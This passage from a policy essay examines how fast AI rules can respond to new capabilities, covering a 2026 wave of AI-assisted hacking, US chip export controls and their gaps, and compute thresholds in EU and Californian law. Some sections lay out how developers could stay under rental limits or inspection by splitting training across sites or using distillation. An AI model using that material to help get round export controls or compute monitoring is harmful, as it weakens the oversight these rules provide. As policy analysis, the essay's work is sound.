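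An earlier start could not have fixed that. The Act does not forbid releasing a model that is good at hacking. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market, but neither step affects copies that people have already downloaded and can strip of safeguards.

The US government acted faster than any legislature. It issued an order in June, two months after Anthropic's announcement, amid concern in Washington about models that can hack, as Martin reports. Neither this order nor the White House SI Force's end-of-year deadline for hiring safety auditors could stop a company in Beijing from publishing a model. The deadline also falls nearly four months after the start of September, when the NCSC says the attacks began to rise.

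The NCSC named cheap open models and resold access as the two sources of the attackers' models. A stricter rule for American developers, had it been in force by January 2026, would have had little direct effect on the open models, which come largely from Chinese companies. Resold access was already illegal, though a duty to check customers' identities might have made it scarcer. A rule could also have slowed the development of open models indirectly if they depend on distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder sees some support for this in Kimi K3's test results. If the accusation is true, better protection of American models would have lengthened the diffusion lag.

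Rules about models also did not cover the attack programs, one of which may have done as much as any new model to start the rise in attacks. ThreatRoundup reports that this program appeared as open-source software in July and that attackers were misusing it within weeks. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on 8 October, but that did not stop it from spreading. Of 8,427 installations that a later count found exposed on the internet, 7,596 first appeared after the removal, though some of those belong to researchers and security testers.

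### Was the problem AI rules or slow patching?

The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It does not present the attacks as a failure of AI policy. Current attack programs are also noisy, so organisations that are watching can easily detect them. One could conclude that the victims needed to install updates and secure their accounts, and that a law on AI models would have been irrelevant.

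Poor security explains why the attacks succeeded but does little to explain why they increased. Japanese companies surely had many of the same weaknesses in the spring, when the commission received fewer than 200 reports a month. The main change by October was that those weaknesses had become easier to find and use. By the NCSC's own account, AI can find in minutes an exposed system that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Removing either cheap AI or poor security would have prevented much of the harm.

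The two causes differ, though, in when a government has to act. A rule on AI models has to be ready before a capability spreads, but governments could have required organisations to install security updates years ago, without any forecast about AI, because updates fix the same weaknesses whether a person or a model exploits them. Legislators have still been slow to act. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of connected products to deal with security flaws, but most of its duties start only in December 2027. Britain has had a certification scheme for basic security, Cyber Essentials, since 2014, but it is voluntary for most organisations and did not prevent the attacks of 2026.

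Better security is therefore the stronger remedy for this wave of attacks, but it may not be enough for the next one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off for the test. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. Kimi K3.1 Pro has not completed AISI's hardest network either, so this capability still seems confined to closed models.

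If open models keep trailing by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, an open model could reach this level between April and July 2027, counting from the day AISI published the result. It could happen earlier, because the tested models existed before the test. A law begun on the day of publication and finished as quickly as SB 53 would apply from December 2027.

### Why biology may leave more time

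Hacking is probably among the AI risks that arrive fastest, because the targets are already online and an attacker can reuse a successful method within minutes. Fraud with cloned voices is similar. Biological misuse is slower because it requires physical steps after someone gets a model.

If these physical steps take *P* months, a rule that starts with the first capable model is in time for the harm if

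*R* < *L* + *P*

*P* was short for hacking. Attacks rose about three months after GLM-5.2 appeared, and part of that time went into building the attack programs. The best-known case in biology suggests that *P* could be years long there. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, began work on biological weapons in 1990 and released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993 without causing a known case of the disease. If *P* were 36 months and the diffusion lag were again seven, lawmakers would have 43 months. American state laws that took 22 or 23 months would be in force well over a year before that deadline. A law that took as long as the EU's rules for general-purpose models would be eight months late.

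Relying on 36 months would be unwise, because the fear about AI and biology is that a model could shorten this work by correcting a novice's mistakes. If it cut *P* to 12 months, lawmakers would have 19 months, and a law that took 22 months would be too late. People who already work in a well-equipped laboratory would need even less time.

The physical steps also give governments something to regulate besides the model. A company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders and customers whichever model a customer has used, including an open-weight one. Most hacking attacks don't require a supplier that could make similar checks.

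Lawmakers who hope to learn from early incidents are at a serious disadvantage with biological attacks. Of the 830 breaches reported in Japan in early October, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people each, and officials could begin to respond while most incidents were still fairly small. But the first successful attack with a contagious pathogen might already be a catastrophe, so a government could not wait for a marked rise in attacks before starting to write a rule.

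## Export controls on AI chips and the delays in applying them

AI developers, like would-be makers of pathogens, depend on suppliers, above all for chips. Chip-based controls regulate AI through its hardware, and the most important so far is the American export control on AI chips for China, which dates from October 2022. Developers need chips long before they have a finished model, so a government can restrict them early, without knowing which capability will come next. But companies redesign, resell and rent out the chips, and officials have often been slow to respond.

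### Why chips are a point of control

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of those in use, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. Three companies supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the densest circuits. A government that can direct these companies, or persuade their governments to, can restrict the supply of chips without having to find every buyer.

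Chips are also physical goods, so somebody has to carry each one across a border, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights over a network. Training a leading model now takes tens of thousands of chips, up from a handful a decade ago, according to Somala and Bye in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), an analysis for Epoch AI. A few smuggled crates would hardly help such a project. They would be plenty for a gang that only wants to run a model it has downloaded, so export controls do much less to constrain that kind of user.

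### How an export control works

American regulations list controlled goods by their technical characteristics. A company that wants to send a listed chip to a restricted country has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, for a licence. BIS can approve the sale, attach conditions or refuse. The rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, so TSMC has to follow them in Taiwan.

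The main limit is on a chip's total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,980 by the bit length of 8 gives a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, which is above the export-control limit of 4,800.

Enforcement depends heavily on sellers, who must check who their customers are and how they plan to use the chips. BIS investigates suspected breaches and can impose fines, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (February 2025), a commentary by two RAND researchers, called BIS "chronically underfunded and understaffed".

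Export controls should be the AI rules most likely to keep pace with the technology, because BIS can make rules much faster than most agencies. It does not need a vote in Congress or public comments before a control applies, and it often issues an "interim final rule", which takes effect before BIS takes comments.

### The first limits and the chips made to fit them

BIS released the first controls on 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for China if it exceeded two limits at once, one on processing performance and one on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. By November Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with a slower connection, and the H800 followed in 2023. Both were legal to sell and could calculate as fast as the originals.

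Commerce officials realised their mistake within about a month, according to RAND, but did not ban the A800 and H800 until October 2023. The revised rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the test of connection speed and added a limit on performance per unit of chip area, so that companies could not avoid the controls by selling many small, powerful chips. By then, Chinese customers including Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance had bought about 790,000 A800s and H800s, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. The new rule did not affect the chips already sold and in use.

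Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit the new limits, and its specifications were public by November 2023. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's processing performance but moves data to and from memory faster, which matters a lot for inference (running a model). Allowing faster memory seemed a minor concession while most progress came from training. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model, and fast inference became much more valuable, but the limits still allowed the H20.

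In early 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that three Chinese companies had ordered more than 1.3 million H20 chips for over $16 billion, enough to more than double China's stock of them. The Trump administration halted sales that April and allowed them again about three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

### A worldwide framework that never applied

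In its last week in office, the Biden administration tried to close several gaps in the chip controls with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The framework extended licensing to most of the world, with different terms for different groups of countries, and added a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. RAND's researchers welcomed it as an answer to smuggling and to Chinese companies building data centres abroad.

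The framework took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies generally had four months, until 15 May, to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before that deadline, after protests from industry and allied governments, the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework and would replace it. BIS formally rescinded most of it only in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says companies had been unsure in the meantime which parts were still valid.

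### The H200 and the position in December 2026

In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same processing performance as the H100 and more memory. The H200 is far more powerful than the H20, and its processing performance is more than three times the 4,800 limit. The Institute for Progress estimated that Chinese developers with chips of this generation could build training clusters as capable as American ones for about 50% more.

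The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January 2026. Under its conditions, a seller could ship to China and Macau no more than half the volume of a product that it shipped to American customers, and the buyer had to screen anyone who used the chips remotely. The government also charged a 25% tariff. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

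China itself then delayed the sales. Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" H200s had arrived, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. In August the Chinese government let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s. Each company's American licence was thought to cover up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

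Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported on 18 November. The halt came while Nvidia had an interim chief executive. Its board had removed Jensen Huang, who had defended sales to China for years. The board reinstated him after 11 days, so the halt may not last.

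The most important change of 2026 took effect on 19 November and applies to chips outside China. Until then, a Chinese company could rent banned chips in a country such as Malaysia and use them over the internet. A data centre anywhere now needs licensed chips if it provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above this limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental deals open to challenge, so courts may have to decide how far the rule applies to past deals.

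As of early December 2026, Nvidia's newest chips remain off limits to China. The H200 can be exported there under licence but was not shipping in mid-November. Large-scale rental abroad also needs a licence.

### How long the gaps stayed open

For each gap, the table counts the months from when officials or the public knew of it to the rule against it. For remote access, the count starts in October 2023, when BIS asked for public comments on the problem.

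| Gap | Known | Rule | Months | What China obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 and H800 | November 2022 | October 2023 | 11 | About 790,000 chips |
| H20 | November 2023 | April 2025, reversed in July | 17 | Much of the 1.9 million H20s and similar chips that CSIS projected for 2024 and 2025 |
| HBM sold separately | July 2024 | December 2024 | 5 | A stockpile for making its own chips |
| TSMC manufacturing for Huawei | October 2024 | January 2025 | 3 | At least hundreds of thousands of chip dies, before the discovery |
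| Renting chips abroad | October 2023 | November 2026 | 37 | Remote capacity equal to about a million H100s in 2026 |

The median delay is 11 months, about as long as California needed to introduce, pass and start applying SB 53. That is slow for BIS, which can put a rule into force within days and filed the November 2026 rule for publication only three days before it applied. Most of the delay therefore came before publication, while officials decided what to do, argued with industry and negotiated with allies.

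The date from which to measure each delay is debatable, especially for the H20. Officials knew what the chip could do and chose to allow it, so the delay could be counted as seven months, starting from the release of o1 in September 2024, when the reasons for concern became much stronger. Nvidia offered a new chip within weeks of each of the first two rules.

If buyers expect an export control, a long delay before it starts can defeat it by giving them time to buy ahead. News of a planned ban on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) came out in July 2024, and the ban followed in December. Chinese buyers stockpiled HBM in the meantime, and RAND's researchers think these purchases were probably enough to supply domestic chip production for a while. A duty to publish a safety framework rarely creates this problem.

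The problem with the Huawei dies was late detection. TSMC had already made them when reports of the violation appeared, so even a rule issued that day would have come too late. Regulators took three months to require manufacturers to check more carefully who was really placing an order, but a faster rule would have helped only with later orders.

### Signs that the controls bind

China has plenty of electricity and money for data centres but not enough good chips. To measure the shortage, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines one of the country's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye counted cooling units in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and used Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. They estimate that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and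 8,000 older ones, together equivalent to some 81,000 H100s.

The Horinger data centre in China is estimated to have about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate ranges from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, but even the top of that range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

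Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Its main chip for the year has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Huawei's total output of computing power is therefore about 1/25 of Nvidia's. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, cannot buy the machines that print the densest circuits, and Chinese substitutes are unlikely before 2030. Somala and Bye think Huawei will still be about four years behind at the end of the decade.

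The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches the same ratio using assumptions meant to favor Huawei, including 2 million chips in 2026. Other estimates differ because they compare different things.

| Source | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Somala and Bye | Computing power made in 2026, Nvidia and Huawei | 25 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | Computing power made in 2026, United States and Huawei | 43–111 to 1 |
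| Cottier and Bye | Colossus 2 and Horinger | 14 to 1 |
| Parrack | AI computing power, United States and China | 9 to 1 |
| CSIS | Number of AI chips at the end of 2025, projected | 3 to 1 |

Feith, of the Hudson Institute, cites Institute for Progress figures that imply an even larger advantage than Somala and Bye's, mainly because the institute assumes that Huawei makes less. The national ratio in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) is smaller, presumably because Chinese companies also own a great deal of Nvidia hardware. CSIS counted chips without adjusting for how powerful they are, and left out smuggled chips and foreign data centres. More than half of the 4.6 million chips it expected China to have were Nvidia models redesigned to fit American limits.

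CSIS argued that the total number of chips in China matters less than whether the country can gather enough in one place for at least one leading developer. It thought China could probably already build clusters of 100,000 chips, and would be able to build larger ones as American clusters grew. The cluster at Horinger, with more than 100,000 chips, supports the first claim but not the second, since the largest American cluster has since reached the equivalent of over a million H100s.

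Chinese developers complain about the controls too. The Institute for Progress quotes DeepSeek's chief executive as saying "Money has never been the problem for us" and blaming the bans on advanced chips. He may have wanted to influence policy, but his remark fits the satellite images.

### Smuggling, rental and home-made chips

Estimates of chip smuggling are rough because those involved hide the numbers. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls*, a ChinaTechNews commentary from December 2026, says that $10 billion of restricted Nvidia chips are in Chinese hands. At $30,000 to $40,000 each, that would be 250,000 to 330,000 chips. This is within the think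 tank's range for 2024, but the two estimates may not cover the same period.

American authorities are investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, over suspected smuggling to China. Members of Congress are examining whether officials mishandled the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Whatever the investigators find, large numbers of chips can evidently go missing. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would make companies verify where their chips are.

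Rental was probably the larger leak in 2026, and until November much of it was legal. Chinese companies had remote access to the equivalent of about 1 million H100s this year and would have had 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post. A million H100s have about twelve times the computing power of Horinger, and roughly as much as all the chips Huawei will make this year.

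The new rule could close most of this leak if operators obey it. Renting out the same million H100s in portions below the limit would take more than 1,300 separate, unlinked data centres, and it would be very hard to train a frontier model across sites that are not allowed to work as one. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, which suggests that Chinese demand abroad is large. The article also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Grace Blackwell chips, possibly in foreign data centres.

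Controls can also encourage China to replace American chips, which would make later controls less effective. According to Cottier and Bye, Huawei had sold about 1.5 million Ascend 910B and 910C chips by the end of March 2026. The Chinese government has also been reluctant to admit the H200. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that the government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than depend on better American ones. But it was just as reluctant when Washington wanted to sell, so relaxing the controls might do little to slow China's effort to replace American chips.

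Huawei's chips have so far been better substitutes for running models (inference) than for training them. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's Ascend chips, run into persistent failures, and gone back to Nvidia for training while using Huawei for inference. RAND's researchers also attributed DeepSeek's earlier reliance on Nvidia to the weaker quality, supply and software of Chinese chips. Export controls may therefore stop limiting inference before they stop limiting training, and inference is what most users, including most attackers, need.

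### The dispute over DeepSeek

In December 2024 DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, a model at about GPT-4's level, for $5.6 million. A month later it released R1, a cheap reasoning model. Many commentators concluded that the export controls had failed, or had even backfired by forcing Chinese engineers to be more efficient.

RAND's researchers concluded that DeepSeek had benefited from slow rules and that the remedy was to make them faster and tighter. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy only because the Commerce Department took a year to correct its first rule. It also had a cluster of 10,000 A100s from before the controls. The researchers also doubt that scarcity made DeepSeek inventive, because if it had, companies with little computing power would lead the field everywhere. American developers benefit from the same methods and, with far more chips, can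 run many more experiments to find new ones.

DeepSeek was a very good developer, but the cost of training V3 was roughly on trend and so less surprising than it seemed. GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier and reportedly cost up to 18 times as much to train. At the two rates of decline used earlier, training costs should have fallen between 11-fold and 42-fold in that time.

Closing the first gap on time would have made DeepSeek's V3 later or more expensive, but would not have prevented it. RAND's researchers write that DeepSeek would have had to use H20s, which have 6.7 times less computing performance than H800s. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s for about 57 days. If raw performance were the only difference, the same number of H20s would have taken just over a year, or DeepSeek could have kept to its schedule with about 13,700 of them. A year is a serious delay for a small company, but Chinese companies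 were buying H20s by the hundred thousand, so a determined buyer could have found 13,700.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies but argues that they rest on an outdated idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint. Developers increasingly improve models through better algorithms and cheaper inference, smugglers can route chips through third countries, and a country can gain a great deal from spreading smaller models through its economy. Chatham House proposes several layers of control, including compute thresholds and checks on who uses advanced models through the cloud. However, its objection to chip controls also applies to compute thresholds, because efficiency gains weaken any fixed limit on hardware.

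Chatham House also cites Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, a 2023 phone whose chip surprised American officials. This example is weaker because it showed that Chinese engineers could make an advanced chip, but not that they could make millions of large ones. Three years later, Huawei still produces about 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia.

The two sides are closer than their conclusions suggest. RAND's researchers say that controls impose "cumulative constraints rather than creating absolute barriers", and Chatham House expects controls to remain a key tool. They disagree about what kept Chinese developers close to the frontier. Closing the gaps in the controls should push these developers back if they relied mostly on chips that got through, but tighter controls will achieve little if the main reason was efficiency.

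Suppose a developer has a ninth of its rival's computing power, in line with Parrack's national ratio, and methods improve sixfold a year. By a rough calculation, the developer would need about 15 months to match the rival's model, or 11 months if its supply of chips also doubled every year. The best open models, most of them Chinese, have trailed by three to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The lag on private tests is not far from what the compute gap alone would predict. The shorter lag on public tests suggests that rented chips, distillation or something else has made up much of the difference, but national ratios are a crude guide to individual companies, so the calculation cannot show which of these is responsible.

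The November rule should provide better evidence. If rented American chips were keeping Chinese developers close to the frontier, their lag ought to grow during 2027 and 2028, once the licence deadline has passed and the current generation of models is outdated. If the lag stays at a few months even though the rule is working, Chatham House's reading becomes much more plausible. Some observers already expect a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, mentions a possible lag of up to nine months, but attributes it to both the export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Because both are happening at once, the size of the lag alone will not show how much access to rented chips mattered.

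Researchers would also need to know which chips each model used, how many, and where. The strongest evidence for Chatham House's reading would be a Chinese model near the frontier trained entirely on Huawei chips, in numbers Huawei can supply, and without outputs from American models. RAND's reading would be best supported if companies that depended on foreign data centres fell behind while those with large stockpiles at home kept up. Chinese developers have little reason to publish such details, particularly if they obtained some of their chips illegally.

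## Why a fixed limit on computing power prevents less each year

Tighter export controls could widen the gap between Chinese and American developers even if Chinese developers reach today's best capabilities in a few years. Whether the controls would then have worked depends on their aim. A relative aim is to keep one actor behind another. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set such an aim in September 2022, when he said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in advanced chips. An absolute aim is to keep a given capability, such as designing a pathogen, from existing outside a few controlled organisations. Better training methods threaten the absolute aim much more than the relative one.

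Suppose a leader trains with *C*ₗ operations and a follower with *C*ᶠ, and both use the same methods. Let *A* be the efficiency of those methods, set at 1 today. Their effective compute is then *C*ₗ × *A* and *C*ᶠ × *A*, and the ratio between the two is *C*ₗ/*C*ᶠ because *A* cancels out. A leader with nine times the compute therefore keeps a ninefold advantage in effective compute, however quickly methods improve.

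*A* does not cancel for the absolute aim. If a capability requires a fixed amount *K*, the follower has it as soon as *C*ᶠ × *A* reaches *K*. As long as *A* keeps growing, a limit on *C*ᶠ only delays this. Cutting a developer's compute to a tenth delays it by ln 10/ln *a* years, where *a* is the factor by which efficiency grows each year. The delay is 15 months if *a* is 6 and just over three years if *a* is 2.1. Cutting compute to a hundredth only doubles the delay.

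The relative aim of keeping a lead has weaknesses too. A lead helps little near a performance ceiling, or if the leader does not use it to prepare defences. But progress in methods can widen the lead if some new methods work only in very large training runs, as the transformer's growing advantage with scale suggests.

### A cluster that shrinks

Suppose a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to produce today, and one chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about 40% of an H100's maximum speed in 16-bit arithmetic, which is realistic because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. A training run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds, so it needs

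10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 29,000 chips

If the computing requirement falls sixfold a year, the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated for leading models, it will be 1,296 times lower after four years. The same run will then need about 22 chips, which fit in three ordinary servers. At $30,000 each, the chips will cost $660,000 instead of $870 million.

The table repeats the calculation with the older estimate for language models, 2.8-fold a year, and with the 2.1-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues' results imply for medium-sized runs.

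| Years from now | Chips if the requirement falls 6-fold a year | 2.8-fold a year | 2.1-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
| 1 | 4,800 | 10,300 | 13,800 |
| 2 | 800 | 3,700 | 6,600 |
| 3 | 130 | 1,300 | 3,100 |
| 4 | 22 | 470 | 1,500 |

The calculation assumes that the developer knows the best methods, has enough data and gets the run right the first time. It also assumes that chips don't get faster. If their speed doubled every two years, the 22 would fall to six, and a developer willing to wait 200 days would need only half as many.

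The most doubtful assumption is that the rate stays the same for four years. Every capability presumably needs some minimum amount of computing power, though nobody knows how much. The training run also shrinks from 10²⁶ FLOP to less than 10²³, and developers at that scale miss some of the gains available to large ones. The columns with slower rates therefore become more plausible towards the bottom of the table. But even 1,500 chips draw only about two megawatts, and it would be hard to tell them from an ordinary data centre in a satellite image.

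The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is fixed at about 760 H100s per data centre. The run in the example needs far more chips than that today, but it would drop below the limit after two years at the fastest rate, three and a half at the middle one and almost five at the slowest. A Chinese company could then legally rent enough chips in one place to reproduce the capability. The rule would still hold back a company that wanted to train the best model of 2030, which will presumably need far more chips.

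Large data centres could already complete the example run quickly. At the same 40% utilisation, Huawei's site at Horinger in China, which has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, would take about five weeks, and Colossus 2 in Tennessee would take two and a half days. It would therefore already be too late for a control meant to prevent China from having a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train at all.

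Some proposals for international agreements depend on the absolute aim. backslashN (2026) describes one, called Plan A, in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*. Under this plan, developers would publish their improvements in method. Its designers considered this safe because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to use these improvements. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may soon be large enough, or already are. Another commenter concluded, more modestly, that covert projects are easier than the designers assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

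Vladimir Nesov replied to backslashN that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. If Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and this year's new methods are three times as efficient, repeating it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. These figures are Nesov's guesses, but the reasoning is sound. If they are right, inspectors would still have a cluster of 29,000 chips to look for. The table shows roughly how long that would last.

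### Capability without one large cluster

The example assumes that a developer gets a capability from one long run on one cluster. Developers increasingly have other ways.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model a lot after pretraining. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The rate of progress on a broader index nearly doubled in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

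Reinforcement learning also uses compute, which a regulator can include in the total. But much of the work is the model attempting problems repeatedly. Separate groups of chips can do this with little communication between them, so reinforcement learning does not require one huge site.

Inference compute can replace some training. Suppose a model finds a working attack on a particular system in one attempt out of 20. If the attempts are independent, 60 of them give a 95% chance that at least one works. The attacker can test each result by running it, so a weaker model with more attempts may be as good as a stronger model. In biology extra attempts help much less, because someone has to test each design in a laboratory.

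Running a model at large scale, however, requires many chips. A person with 22 chips might train the model in the example but could not run a million copies of it. A limit on chips therefore still restricts how many targets an attacker can try at once, even after it no longer restricts who can have the capability.

Distillation shortens the training run itself. DeepSeek trained its 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 800,000 examples produced with the help of R1. By a rough calculation, that took less than 10²² FLOP, about what three H100s can do in 100 days. The estimate leaves out the computing power Alibaba used to train the original Qwen model, but anyone could download that model for free. An inspector looking for large clusters would not have noticed such a project.

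Developers can also spread a training run over several sites. Normally the chips exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, in which each site trains separately for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. In a small experiment with eight groups of chips, it cut communication 500-fold without making the model worse. A year later the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on up to 112 H100 chips on three continents.

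INTELLECT-1 took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of 10²⁶, so it does not prove that anyone could train a frontier model this way. But it is close to what the example capability would need after four years at the fastest rate. The two trends reinforce each other. Splitting the example run into sites of 760 chips takes 39 sites today but only seven a year from now, if the requirement falls sixfold and splitting the run loses no efficiency. In practice it would lose some, and more with many sites. American rules already count linked data centres as one, but officials would have to discover the link, which is harder if the sites exchange data rarely and over ordinary connections.

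### Thresholds in European and Californian law

Compute thresholds in law face the same problem as export controls, although most trigger duties rather than limit compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce serious risks. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold if it judges the model comparably capable.

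California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, as National Law Review explains. A developer that exceeds only the compute threshold must publish a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

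Neither threshold specifies how precise the operations must be. A modern chip can do at least twice as many 8-bit operations a second as 16-bit ones, so two companies that use the same chips for the same time can report quite different totals. The processing limit in the export controls avoids this problem by accounting for bit length.

In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models were above the EU's compute threshold and two were above California's. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how those numbers will grow. It assumes that total compute for AI will rise about fourfold a year and that 30–40% of it will go into training models for release. It divides that training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017 to 2023. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a similar approach but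 counts only "notable" models, such as those that are widely used or set records.

| Forecast | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | Above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, by the end of 2028 | 103 to 306 (median 165) | 45 to 148 (median 81) |
| Epoch AI, by the start of 2027 | not given here | 10 to 80 (median scenario 30) |
| Epoch AI, by 2030 | not given here | 61 to 528 (median scenario 235) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals, whereas Epoch AI's run from a conservative to an aggressive scenario. The number of models a regulator must handle could differ from both sets of estimates. The EU does not regulate models available only elsewhere, which lowers the count, but some companies that modify an existing model may have duties of their own, which raises it. A single developer may also have several models on the list and can reuse much of its paperwork across them.

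An office that prepared for 30 models could face five times as many by the end of 2028. Most of them would be well behind the frontier by then, and checking them would leave inspectors less time for the few that can do something new.

### Capable models below the line

A fixed threshold can also miss important models. GPT-4 was above the EU's threshold, but training DeepSeek's comparable V3 took only about a third of the threshold amount, roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the model size and amount of training data that DeepSeek published. V3's successor R1, which reasoned much better, needed little extra compute.

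This problem also arises with models at the frontier, though for a time it seemed limited to followers. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, in many cases considerably less, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, according to a later clarification from Anthropic that backslashN relays.

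Some leading models may still be above California's line of 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov expects Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above it, which is consistent with the word "most" in the disclosure. If they are, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to follow its published safety framework. But SB 53 requires transparency reports only for new frontier models, so Anthropic does not have to publish one for a Claude model below the line, however capable the model is. Anthropic usually publishes safety reports anyway. A company that had never trained a model above the line would not be covered at all, even if its models were as good as those Claude models.

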